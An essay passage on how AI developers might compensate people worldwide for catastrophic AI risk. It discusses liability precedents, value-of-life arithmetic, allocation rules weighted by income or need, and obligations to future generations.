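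The nuclear treaties have large gaps as models for AI. They pay only after an accident, so people who live beside a reactor for forty years without one receive nothing. The sums are also small compared with compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident, which has run to tens of billions of dollars. And the supplementary fund, unlike the Vienna Convention, does not cover damage inside countries that have not joined.

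In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers how such schemes might work for AI. The nuclear rules send every claim to one operator, which must carry insurance. An AI system may have no obvious equivalent to that operator. If a start-up in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American company's model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the start-up is easier to sue than the American company, but it may have little money. The law on the American company's responsibility is unsettled. This problem is less serious for the largest risks, since only a few companies can build the most capable systems.

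Tran also looks at the no-fault schemes that international agencies set up for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Victims did not have to prove negligence, and the schemes covered people in war zones and in countries with weak courts. But vaccination protects the public, while AI companies work largely for profit. If governments paid for the harm, taxpayers would cover the losses while shareholders kept the profits. A company-financed fund would avoid this objection. Tran doubts that countries competing over AI will agree on a common scheme soon, and proposes no particular design.

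### Paying governments or paying people

Even a scheme that covered every country would have to decide whether to pay governments or individuals. Canada paid the US government for the damage from the Trail smelter because the dispute was between states, but under the supplementary nuclear convention, people who suffer damage can enforce their own claims.

Paying governments has some advantages over paying people directly. A payment of $6 is hardly worth delivering to a remote village, but $6 for each of Malawi's roughly 22 million people comes to about $130 million, which could pay for a lot of clinics. A government can also reach people who have no bank account. Each government's share would have to depend on its population. If every state received the same sum, Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would get more than 100,000 times as much per person as India.

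The money may never reach the people who bear the risk. In 1965 Japan gave South Korea $300 million in grants and $200 million in loans as part of a settlement after its colonial rule. South Korea's government, then under a military strongman, spent most of the money on industry, including a steelworks that helped the country grow rich. But Koreans whom Japan had forced to work during the war received little of the money, and in 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ruled that the settlement had not ended their own claims against Japanese companies.

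Some rulers would keep AI payments for themselves. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that international rules let political elites take their countries' natural resources without restraint, and these payments could enrich the same people. They accept that benefits may pass through governments, provided each person can actually experience them. A payment that a dictator keeps does not compensate his subjects.

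A democratic government has a better claim to receive the money for its citizens, because they can vote it out if they dislike how it spends their share. The outvoted minority may still want cash, however. Refugees and stateless people often have no government to act for them.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United Nations found a workable way to compensate people, mostly through their governments but also through UN agencies. Its compensation commission eventually paid about $52 billion, raised from Iraqi oil. Governments submitted claims for individuals, passed on the payments and had to account for what they distributed. Hundreds of thousands of migrant workers from countries such as Egypt and India received fixed sums because they had been forced to flee. UN agencies filed claims for people whom no government would represent, including many Palestinians.

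AI payments could follow the same pattern, going through governments that show where the money went and bypassing those that do not. Mobile phones now make direct payment possible in many poor countries, and independent clinics could provide care where cash would attract thieves or tax collectors. Neither would work in North Korea, where the government controls both phones and clinics. A trustee could hold North Koreans' shares until they could be paid safely, but some who had borne the risk would die before then.

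## Need and the size of each share

A scheme that reached everyone who bears the risk would still need an *allocation rule*, which sets how much each person or country receives. The rule could start from the expected loss, measured in money instead of years of life. This is *p* × *V*, where *p* is the probability of the harm and *V* is the value of what a person would lose. Lives have no market price, so economists infer one from how people deal with small risks.

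### The price of a small chance of death

Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. On average, the added risk will kill one of them a year, and together they receive $10 million. That sum is the *value of a statistical life*, the money value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk. By the same arithmetic, residents of the factory town who want $5,000 to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying put the value at $5 million.

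In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes that American agencies value a life at $10 million or more. At $10 million, a 1% risk of death is an expected loss of $100,000 for each American, which is more than the country's yearly output per person. A 0.1% risk is an expected loss of $10,000.

The multiplication only works for small risks. A man who would take $10,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying might refuse $5 million for a 50% chance, and no sum would persuade most people to accept certain death. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is far above the risks that wage studies cover. A one-off risk of 1 in 1,000 is a safer example to use, and it is well below the risk that several heads of AI companies have said they expect.

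The answer also depends on whether economists ask people what they would pay to escape a danger or what they would demand to bear it. A Nigerian with an income of $1,200 a year cannot pay more than she has, but she can demand any sum. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people asked, on average, about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. The gap was wider for things that people rarely buy and sell. Jobs may be an exception, since Thomas Kniesner, Kip Viscusi and James Ziliak found in 2014 that American workers put about the same price on danger whether they were moving to riskier or safer jobs.

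Compensation should be based on what people would accept to bear the risk. Asking what the Nigerian would pay to avoid it assumes that developers are entitled to endanger her unless she pays them not to. The usual values may therefore understate what she is owed, perhaps by several times, although the study of workers suggests a smaller error.

### How compensation can favour the rich

Across countries, the value of a statistical life rises roughly in proportion to income, as Viscusi and Clayton Masterman found in 2017. If *y* is a person's yearly income and *k* is the ratio of the value of a life to income, the developer owes

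*p* × *k* × *y*.

An American with an income of $90,000 and a life valued at $10 million has a *k* of about 111. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, the debt is about 11% of a year's income. The American would get $10,000 and the Nigerian $133.

Valuing lives this way makes sense when a country is deciding how to spend its own money. If Nigeria spent up to $10 million for each life that safer roads would save, it would have nothing left for clinics that could save far more people with the same money. But the low figure reflects what Nigerians can afford to spend on their own safety, so it is a poor guide to what an American company with more money should pay them. Nigerians would settle for less because they are poor, and a developer that paid them only that much would be profiting from their poverty.

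Many people find it offensive to value a rich person's life above a poor person's. In 1995, economists writing for the UN's climate panel valued a death in a rich country at about $1.5 million and a death in a poor one at a tenth of that or less. India and other developing countries objected, and the panel's summary for governments did not endorse the figures. American agencies value the lives of their own citizens equally, using the same figure for a banker in Manhattan and a farm worker in Mississippi.

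Kenneth Feinberg had to apply such a rule after the September 11, 2001 attacks. Congress required him to consider lost earnings when he compensated the victims' families, so his awards for deaths ranged from $250,000 to more than $7 million. He later argued that every family should have received the same amount. When he distributed donations after the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, he paid the families of the dead equally.

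Perhaps the trouble comes from putting a price on lives at all. A developer could try to make good the same loss of *welfare* for everyone, rich or poor. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, which means that each doubling of income does a person the same amount of good. Suppose the risk costs each person *L* units of welfare. The payment *c* that makes up for it satisfies

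ln(*y* + *c*) = ln(*y*) + *L*,

so

*c* = *y* × (e^*L* − 1).

The payment is again proportional to income. If *L* is 0.1, the American needs $9,465 and the Nigerian $126. A rule that counts their welfare equally pays the American 75 times as much, because $126 is worth as much to the Nigerian as $9,465 is to the American.

If extra money loses its value faster than the logarithm implies, the payments are more unequal. Under one common alternative, the payment rises with the square of income, so the richer person would get more than 5,000 times as much as the poorer one.

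A dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Making up for a loss therefore takes fewer dollars if the victim is poor, but someone trying to do as much good as possible should send the dollars to the poor. *Need weighting*, which gives a larger share to people who are poorer or worse off, follows from the aim of doing the most good.

The welfare rule also treats the Nigerian's poverty as the baseline to restore. Compensation normally works this way, but it is odd to call this equal treatment when her life is at risk.

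### Four rules in four countries

Suppose a fund has $214 billion for the 2.1 billion people of the United States, Germany, India and Nigeria, an average of $100 each. The table shows what each person would receive. The incomes are recent, rounded figures for output per person at market exchange rates. The need-weighted rule makes each payment inversely proportional to income, so a person with half the income gets twice the money.

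| Country | Population | Income per person | Life valued by income | Equal welfare, log utility | Equal per head | Need-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 345 million | $90,000 | $472 | $472 | $100 | $3.40 |
| Germany | 84 million | $60,000 | $315 | $315 | $100 | $5.10 |
| India | 1.47 billion | $3,000 | $16 | $16 | $100 | $103 |
| Nigeria | 240 million | $1,200 | $6 | $6 | $100 | $256 |

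Under either income-based rule, Americans would get 76% of the fund, though they are 16% of the people. Need weighting would give them about 0.5%. Indians would get nearly the same from need weighting as from equal payments, so for them the important choice is whether to reject the income-based rules. Nigerians would get much more from need weighting than from equal payments.

All four rules fit one formula, in which each person's payment is proportional to

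*y*^(−*e*).

Setting *e* to −1 gives the two income-based rules, 0 gives equal payments, and 1 gives the need-weighted rule. An intermediate value of one half would give an American $20, a German $25, an Indian $111 and a Nigerian $175.

Market exchange rates exaggerate the differences in income between countries, because a dollar buys more in India than in Germany. Adjusted for local prices, the average Indian income is about four times as high as at market rates, which cuts the gap with the United States from 30 times to seven or eight. A need-weighted payment based on national averages would also give a banker in Lagos 75 times as much as a homeless man in Los Angeles.

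Equal payments fit compensation best. People in all four countries would die in an extinction, and a government that values its citizens' lives equally has no obvious reason to value a foreigner's life less when its own companies create the danger. By the welfare formula's standard, equal payments overpay the Nigerian and underpay the American, but the formula restores each person's welfare exactly only by treating the Nigerian's life as worth less money.

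### What the money on offer would cover

Anthropic's fund is the easiest pledge to value now that the company's shares trade. The earlier figure of $6 per person was based on a company value of about $1 trillion. When its first day of trading closed in November, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The fund's 5% stake was then worth $87.5 billion, or about $10.70 for each of 8.2 billion people.

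The amount can change quickly. The shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026). Estimates of the company's total value also differ. 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) put it at $1.57 trillion on 3 December. The shares were then well above their first-day close, so this estimate must have used a lower share count than ABC News did. Depending on the day and the share count, 5% comes to between $6 and $13 a person.

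The world's yearly output is about $117 trillion. If a risk of 1 in 1,000 creates a debt of 11% of a year's income, the total debt is about $13 trillion, or an average of $1,600 per person. Anthropic's fund would cover two-thirds of 1% of that, and the company's entire value would cover only about an eighth. Senator Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund could pay a little over half if the government sold all the fund's assets at once and distributed the money worldwide, but nobody has suggested doing that. If every life were valued as highly as an American's, the debt would be $82 trillion.

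Anthropic would owe only part of this. If it created a fifth of the danger, it would owe $2.6 trillion, about 30 times the fund. AI's benefits might further reduce what Anthropic owes the people who receive them.

Suppose an American life is valued at $10 million and lives elsewhere are valued according to income. Then $10.70 would compensate an American for a risk of death of about 1 in 930,000, a German for 1 in 620,000, an Indian for 1 in 31,000, and a Nigerian for 1 in 12,500. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of at least a 1-in-10,000 chance that AI would kill 800 million people or more by 2030. If everyone faced a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the payment would fall slightly short even for the Nigerian, whose life is given the lowest value of the four.

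The size of the debt also makes prevention look attractive. Reducing a 1-in-1,000 risk by 1% would be worth $130 billion to the people exposed, more than the entire fund. It is unclear whether $87.5 billion of safety research could achieve that reduction.

### How much risk is worth accepting

The gains from AI could exceed a debt of $13 trillion, so the debt alone does not prove that AI is a mistake. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all of humanity whether to develop advanced AI. Without it, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. With it, AI runs the economy and consumption grows far faster, unless the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once.

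The planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For consumption *C*, Growiec and Prettner measure welfare as

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ).

When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm, and welfare can rise without limit. When θ is 1.5, welfare can never exceed 2, however rich people become, so there is less to gain from taking the risk. With 30% growth and a 3% discount on future welfare, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of extinction if θ is 1, 0.28% if θ is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is within the range that studies of people's behaviour support.

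On that assumption, a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be acceptable. But the calculation leaves out any aversion to inequality, so the planner adds up the world's consumption regardless of who enjoys it. A Nigerian whose income stayed at $1,200 would have borne the risk for the sake of other people's growth. Like the Kaldor–Hicks test, the calculation shows at most that the winners could afford to compensate her.

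Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make AI safe if nobody could stop its development. Even with θ at 1, the planner would permanently give up 87.5% of consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% annual growth, the economy grows eightfold in seven or eight years, so the sacrifice would set consumption back by only about that long. It would be much harder to accept for people whose own incomes were not growing.

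In a related case, where extinction would otherwise be certain after 100 years, countries would share the cost in proportion to their consumption. The United States would pay $17.3 trillion a year, or 64% of its output. When shares are set in proportion to income, Americans would pay the most for prevention and receive the most in compensation.

Jones makes more modest assumptions and considers only people alive today. He compares AI with COVID-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output as they limited their economic activity. In his model, a country spends a share *s* of its income on reducing the risk, and the best share satisfies

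*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *v*.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and *v* is the value of a life as a multiple of yearly consumption. If η is 0.01, which is a cautious guess, δ is 1% and *v* is 180, the share is about 1.8%.

In Jones's full baseline, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% of output a year for ten years. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it would remain however much was spent, and that spending a whole year's output would eliminate half of the rest. When Jones varied these assumptions across 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but in a third of them it was zero.

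Spending also falls to zero in the baseline if the risk is 0.1%, because the safety it buys is no longer worth the cost. Yet an average American's expected loss at that risk is still $10,000, so a risk can be too expensive to reduce and still large enough to require compensation. The same calculation gives little reason to expect that $87.5 billion of research would do more for people than a payment, though Jones treats the effectiveness of research as highly uncertain.

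Poverty also affects how much risk people would take in return for growth. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. If welfare is logarithmic in consumption, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. If extra consumption loses value faster, with a θ of 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

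The rule behind these results is to continue as long as a year of life is worth less, in years of consumption, than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones puts a year of the average American's life at six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 10% divided by 2%, or five, so the American should stop at once. With logarithmic welfare, the corresponding value for an Indian who consumes a thirtieth as much is

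6 + ln(1/30) ≈ 2.6.

She should carry on. Jones concludes more generally that people in the poorest countries, and poor people in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

The Indian villager would accept the gamble more readily, but that doesn't mean a developer owes her less. She would accept it for the growth, and she may never receive any. There is also reason to distrust the model for people this poor. With a θ of 2, Jones's formula gives a *negative* value to a year lived on less than a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700. Billions of people live on less and plainly want to go on living. Jones fitted the formula to Americans, and it can't be used to calculate what to pay an Indian villager.

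### When need should count

The best argument for considering need is that there isn't enough money to pay every debt in full. If Anthropic's fund paid the same fraction of every income-based debt, the American would receive $67 of his $10,000 and the Nigerian about 90 cents of her $133. Equal payments of $10.70 would be fairer, but an American would hardly notice the money.

When an American company goes bankrupt and cannot pay everyone it owes, its workers collect recent unpaid wages, up to a limit, before most suppliers and lenders without collateral get anything. A bank can absorb the loss more easily than a cleaner who is behind on the rent. An AI fund could likewise pay the poorest risk-bearers first. The World Bank counts roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day. Dividing $87.5 billion among them would give each person about $110, or at least five weeks' income.

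This would leave the American unpaid, but he would still have a claim if more money came in. Need determines the order of payment here without changing what anyone is owed. The argument also weakens as the fund grows. If developers could pay everyone $1,600, a German could reasonably ask why she should keep waiting.

A second argument is that poor people have no reserves. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, rich countries have better safety nets and more retraining programmes for workers who lose their jobs, while poorer governments have little spare money for either. The blog post is about economic disruption, but the same weakness would matter in a catastrophe that people survived.

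Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack cuts everyone's income by 40% for a year, and a person needs $600 a year to stay alive. The American's income above that minimum falls from $89,400 to $53,400. The Nigerian's falls from $600 to $120. If welfare depends on the logarithm of income above the minimum, the Nigerian loses about three times as much welfare as the American.

For survivable catastrophes, need affects the size of the loss, so accurate compensation has to count it. But counting it does not reverse the result of the welfare formula. To make up for a 1% chance of such an attack, the American would need about $460 and the Nigerian just under $10. The Nigerian would get a larger share of her income, 0.8% compared with 0.5% of his, but the American would still get more dollars. The argument also does not apply to extinction, when savings are useless.

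Rich companies may also have a duty to help the poor that has nothing to do with risk. Developers would then pay everyone equally for the danger and give separately to people in need. Keeping the two payments separate would stop a company from presenting a clinic in Nigeria as payment to a pensioner in Germany, or from cutting its aid because it had started to pay for risk. It would also require more money. A company with a single $87.5 billion fund would have to decide how much to spend on each, and neither duty determines the split.

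Governments have already argued about how to combine population and need in a formula. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, must share some of the proceeds fairly among countries, with particular regard to the interests and needs of developing states. Its finance committee has studied formulas that start from each country's share of world population and raise the shares of countries with lower incomes. The size of the increase depends on a number that governments have to agree on, much like *e* in the formula for the four countries. Because the payments to each country could be small, the committee has also considered putting the money into a common fund.

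The Authority has yet to share out any mining royalties, so nobody knows how well such a formula would work once there is money to divide. The formula is a better model for sharing AI's profits than for repaying what is owed to people who have borne its risk. The law of the sea treats the minerals as the common heritage of mankind, and people who share an inheritance and have suffered no loss can agree to give the poorest among them more. Someone who has borne a risk already has a claim that the others cannot cancel by a vote.

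The Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022 to help developing countries with damage from climate change, uses a cruder rule. Its board reserved at least half of the first $250 million in grants for the least developed countries and small island states. A minimum share like this is easy to administer and protects countries that might lose out to larger ones. But India and Nigeria, where hundreds of millions of poor people live, belong to neither group, while the UN's list of small island states includes Singapore, a rich country.

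Governments also set up the fund without any mention of debt. When they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated in the accompanying decision that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation, as the United States and other rich countries had insisted. The International Court of Justice advised in 2025 that a state that breaks its climate obligations may still owe reparation under general international law, but contributions to the fund remain voluntary. By the end of 2025 governments had pledged less than $1 billion, while estimates of the damage run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

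AI companies might accept a need-weighted fund on the same terms. Poor countries could receive money years before anyone settled who owed what, which would considerably help families living on $3 a day. But the companies would decide how much to give, and people who received nothing could not demand a share.

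## Generation: what could be owed to people not yet born

A fund that paid only people alive today would leave out the about 130 million children who will be born next year. They will live with the same danger as their older brothers and sisters, so it would be odd to exclude them. In ten years, about one person in seven will have been born after today.

An AI fund could fairly easily include children born while the danger lasts by adding each child at birth. Alaska, for example, pays its yearly oil dividend to babies as well as adults. It would be harder to include people born after a catastrophe or after the danger has passed.

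### Three possible futures

If AI kills everyone, the people who might have lived later will never exist, so they can neither suffer the loss nor be compensated for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that possible people have no right to come into existence, so the rights of future people cannot fully explain why it matters that anyone lives after us. Extinction could still be the worst thing that ever happened. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value today makes sense only if others will live after them. That is a reason to prevent extinction, and perhaps a complaint for people alive now, but it does not create a debt to people who are never born.

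Suppose instead that an AI-assisted pandemic kills a billion people in 2040 and leaves hospitals and power grids in ruins for decades. Amina, born in Malawi in 2060, grows up poorer and sicker than she might have if developers had been more careful. Money or medical supplies set aside now might reach her. Philosophers have found it hard to explain why she has suffered a loss, even though it seems obvious that she has.

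If AI goes well, a child born in 2060 may be far richer than anyone today and have cures for diseases that kill his great-grandparents. Money saved today could easily reach him, but he may not need it. If the danger from AI has passed by the time he is born, nobody will have exposed him to it, and if it hasn't, the companies operating then can pay him for the risk he bears.

### The non-identity problem

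Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* explains the difficulty about Amina with two examples from nuclear power. In the first, a lazy technician does not check a tank of waste, and two centuries later radiation leaks out and kills or injures thousands of people. The technician's choice does not affect who is born, so the victims can truly say that they would have been better off if he had done his job.

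In the other example, a community chooses between two energy policies. The risky one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for two centuries and then causes a similar catastrophe. This choice does affect who is born. Under different policies, people marry different partners or have children at different times, and a child conceived a month later grows from a different egg and sperm. Even small events can have this effect. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. After two centuries of the risky policy, probably nobody alive would have existed under the safe one.

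The risky policy was therefore not worse for any of its victims, as long as their lives are worth living, because they would never have been born under the safe one. Yet it is hard to believe that the community did nothing wrong, a conflict known as the *non-identity problem*.

Amina is in the same position. If governments had slowed AI down in the 2020s, people would have held different jobs and met different partners, and her parents would probably have had other children or never met. The problem does not arise for people who are already alive, so it hardly matters for a catastrophe in the next few years. It also does not arise for some later victims. If an engineer in 2060 skips a safety test and the system kills people a week later, those people would have existed anyway, like the technician's victims.

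The problem is especially awkward for compensation. Nozick's test would require developers to leave Amina as well off as she would have been without their act, but without it she would never have existed, so there seems to be nothing to make up for. Children with serious genetic disorders have sometimes sued doctors who failed to warn their parents of the risk before conception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have reasoned similarly and rejected such claims because the child would not exist if the doctors had done their jobs.

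Some philosophers accept that nobody wrongs people like Amina. David Boonin thinks those who disagree are confusing being badly off because of someone's choice with being made worse off by it, since in ordinary life the two usually occur together. But many people who understand the difference still object to the risky policy. Parfit found that he cared no less about the future after noticing the point about identity.

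### What Amina could claim

Suppose a decent life in 2060 costs $3,000 a year. Amina, born in Malawi, has $2,000 a year, and Karl, born the same year in Germany, has $20,000. If developers had been careful, different people would have been born instead of Amina and Karl, with $10,000 a year in Malawi and $40,000 in Germany.

One reply to the non-identity problem is to redefine harm. On a *threshold* view, an action harms a person if it leaves her below a level that everyone ought to reach, even if she could not have been better off. Amina would then count as harmed and be owed the $1,000 a year needed to reach that level, rather than the $8,000 gap between her and the person who might have lived instead, while Karl would be owed nothing.

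The result depends on where the minimum is set. If it is the standard of living that people enjoy today, rather than just basic needs, Karl could have a claim too. A threshold also misses some obvious harms. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thief steals a rich man's new convertible, which harms the owner even though he still has far more than enough. The encyclopedia's solution is to keep the ordinary comparison for people who would have existed anyway and add the threshold for those who would not. Karl's father, born in 2025, could then claim for the $20,000 a year that he lost, while Karl, who lives in the same house on the same income, could claim nothing.

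Another reply is that Amina will have rights when she is alive, and people can violate them by what they do now. They can do so without knowing who she will be. A council that builds a school, for example, must make it safe for whoever attends, including children not yet born. Some philosophers disagree because they think only someone who can enforce or waive a right can hold it, and Amina can do neither today. Others argue that she would waive any right whose protection would have prevented her birth.

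In *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, Rendall (2011) answers the argument about waiving with a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a couple agree to have a child and sell him into slavery. The boy might prefer slavery to never existing, but that does not make the bargain fair. Rendall concludes that people owe later generations a fair share as well as enough to live on. This would give Karl a claim, though its size depends on what share is fair.

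Rendall also discusses a chemical plant that can make a profit only by disposing of its waste dangerously. Two people meet at the plant and have a child, who develops cancer from the pollution. The child would not exist if the plant had closed, but few people would accept this as the company's defence. Most would probably expect the company to pay for the child's treatment. Amina could similarly ask for the medicine and clean water that her rights guarantee. It would be harder to justify compensating her for the difference between her life and someone else's.

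Amina's best argument may rest on what happens after her conception. The philosopher George Sher made a similar argument about historical injustice. Suppose a developer owes her parents $10,000 for endangering them and never pays. If it had paid the day after Amina was conceived, she would still have been born, and her family would have been $10,000 richer. The developer's continuing refusal to pay therefore makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. Her parents might also leave her their unpaid claim, as they could leave her a house. Neither argument covers a ruined power grid, but under either one, a debt owed to people alive now would survive their deaths.

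Parfit prefers an *impersonal* reply, which does not depend on who exists. He compares two medical programmes that would each result in 1,000 fewer children a year being born with the same disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the children who benefit would have been born anyway. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that different, healthy children are born. Parfit thinks the programmes are equally worthwhile. He concludes that if a choice changes who will live but not how many people there will be, the outcome with the worse-off people is the worse one.

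This gives a strong reason to choose safer AI, but it gives Amina no personal claim to money. A government that wanted only the best future could spend its money on her neighbour, or on preventing the next disaster, if that did more good. Impersonal views also face a problem when the size of the population changes. If all that matters is total well-being, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Parfit called this the "repugnant conclusion".

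Amina's claim to a decent minimum is the most secure, because no one has to show that she would otherwise have been richer. Karl's claim is much weaker.

### Does the future owe the present?

If AI goes well, later generations might owe a debt to people alive now, who carry the danger but receive less of the gain. People born in 2100, for example, would have medicines developed with AI without having shared the risk.

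Future people cannot pay present people, but *A World Climate Bank* (Broome and Foley, 2016) illustrates a way around this with two imaginary islands. Factories on Windward Island send smog to Leeward Island, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send back payment for cleaner air. But the Windward Islanders regularly float gifts downwind, so they can cut the smog and compensate themselves by keeping some of the gifts.

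People alive today also leave later generations roads, cities and unused natural resources. Broome and Foley propose that people today invest less in these and more in cutting greenhouse gas emissions, so that they need not consume less. A World Climate Bank would sell bonds to pay for the change and compensate people who lose by it. Later generations would inherit fewer roads but a safer climate, and could still be better off overall.

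Pensions can have a similar effect. A young worker pays for an old person's pension now and collects her own from people born later. Higher pensions would therefore move wealth from later people to earlier ones, even if their lives never overlapped.

*Is there anything like green bonds for x-risk mitigation?*, a question on an effective altruism forum, asks whether debt that future people repay could also fund other projects for the long-term future. Such debt might cover some of the costs of caution in AI. For example, if a safer AI programme delivered new medicines three years late, governments could borrow to give patients better care in the meantime, and the people who inherited a safer world would repay the loan.

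Governments could also use the idea to pay people for the risk. Spread over ten years, the $13 trillion debt for a 1-in-1,000 risk of death comes to about $160 per person a year. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output, or about $30 trillion a year, so moving a little over 4% of that into consumption would cover the payments. People would receive the money before anyone knew whether AI had gone well, whereas the share Bostrom and colleagues recommend comes only after a success.

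Broome and Foley want to pay people today to cut their emissions only because governments have refused to ask for sacrifices. They do not think that emitters have a right to compensation. If someone hurts you every day and you pay him to stop, both of you may gain, but he has still treated you unjustly. The same objection applies to paying AI companies to be careful, but not to paying the girl in Azerbaijan, who endangers nobody.

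Even so, it is hard to see why people born in 2100 would owe her anything. They will not have chosen to endanger her, and nobody will have asked whether they wanted the benefits. Nozick argued that you cannot throw books into people's houses and then demand payment for them. The developers owe the debt, though later generations may be a convenient source of money. Taxing AI profits would be a fairer way to repay the loan than having taxpayers in 2100 repay all of it while shareholders kept the profits.

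Leaving later generations less capital does not necessarily take anything they own. Davidson, in *Wrongful Harm to Future Generations*, points out that future property comes from present entitlements, which complicates the idea that people today can violate a later generation's right to it. But if people today left too little for a decent life, later generations could still have grounds for complaint.

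### Problems with borrowing from later generations

Kelleher (2015), in *Is There a Sacrifice-Free Solution to Climate Change?*, doubts the economic argument that everyone can gain from addressing climate change. He starts with two office workers, Brittany and Tyler. Brittany would pay up to $10 for Tyler to smoke one fewer cigarette, and Tyler would accept $4, so any price in between benefits both. The bargain works because the same two people exist before and after it, and each can say what it is worth to them. People living in 2100 can't tell us now what they would pay for safer AI, and different policies would lead to different people being born.

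Broome (2018), in *Efficiency and Future Generations*, agrees that this is a serious problem. Economists usually call a change an improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. When the two futures being compared contain different people, one natural way to extend the test is to ask only those who exist in both. The table adapts one of Broome's examples to show how this extension can fail.

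| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | Poor | Rich | Never born |
| Future B | Never born | Poor | Rich |
| Future C | Rich | Never born | Poor |

Only Ben exists in both A and B, and he prefers A. Only Chloe exists in both B and C, and she prefers B. Only Ana exists in both C and A, and she prefers C. So A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, and a government can't use this circular ranking to choose among them.

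Broome's solution is to judge how well off people are by their preferences if they would exist whatever is chosen, and to judge everyone else by their resources. A change is then an improvement if the first group gains and whoever lives later receives a package of goods at least as beneficial as before. This would allow people today to leave fewer roads if they also left a safer world. But it protects only the total, so later Malawians could get less as long as later Germans got enough to make up for it. Broome admits that the new definition weakens the practical importance of the economic argument.

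Kelleher thinks the non-identity problem supports a more philosophical route to a solution without sacrifice. One could argue, for instance, that leaving less capital makes no later person worse off, because different people would have been born if we had left more. But the same reasoning would excuse leaving Amina a ruined country, so someone who rejects it in her case can hardly use it to justify leaving less capital.

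Other critics are more concerned with whether the plan would work. In *A World Climate Bank*, a reply to Broome and Foley, Arrhenius asks why rich governments could not themselves buy out the fossil fuel companies. They could get a lower price than a bank, because they can threaten the owners with nationalisation or unfavourable laws. Governments have the same power over AI companies, so they may not need to pay those companies to be careful.

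The University of Nottingham's *Can our grandchildren help us fund the transition to net zero?* sets out the objection that nobody can shift the burden of this transition onto future generations. Most investment benefits people alive now, so they would bear much of the loss if it were cut. Although a single country can borrow abroad and repay later, the world as a whole has no outside lender. Lawlor (2016) warns in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change* that Broome and Foley's approach could harm both present and future generations.

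For AI, the greatest difficulty is that people would have to spend the money before they knew the outcome. People in 2060 will hardly miss a few roads if AI has made the world rich, but if it has caused a catastrophe, Amina will inherit fewer hospitals as well as a ruined power grid. Governments could make the bonds repayable only if the world economy grew past a certain size, which would spare her the debt but not replace the missing hospitals. It would be safer to cut investment in things that would be of little use after a catastrophe, such as some data centres.

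### How to keep a share for later

John Rawls asked how much each generation should save for the next. He imagined people choosing a rule without knowing which generation they belonged to. They would accept only a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed. Rawls thought they would agree to save until a society had secure and just institutions. After that, each generation would have to preserve those institutions and leave its successors at least the equivalent of what it had received, but would not have to make them richer.

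Rawls's principle gives little support to a fund for people who will be far richer than we are. It gives more support to protecting courts and elections from a company or government that might use AI to take control of them. Rawls thought each generation should save in order to establish and preserve just institutions, so leaving children great wealth under a dictator would not satisfy his principle.

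The Canadian economist John Hartwick proposed a rule in 1977 for countries that live off a resource that will run out, such as oil. They should invest all of the *rent*, meaning what the resource earns beyond the cost of extracting it, in lasting capital such as factories and ports. If *q* is the rent on each barrel, *R* is the number of barrels extracted a year and *K* is the country's capital, then

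d*K*/d*t* = *qR*.

Under certain conditions, consumption then stays constant forever. If capital earns a return of *i*, the yearly change in output is *i*(*qR*) + *q*(d*R*/d*t*), and the yearly change in investment is *R*(d*q*/d*t*) + *q*(d*R*/d*t*). Consumption is output minus investment, so it changes by

*R*(*iq* − d*q*/d*t*).

Owners who extract oil efficiently are indifferent between selling a barrel now and selling it next year, so *q* grows at the rate *i* and the expression is zero. The result also assumes a constant population, no new technology, and machines that can replace oil as it runs out.

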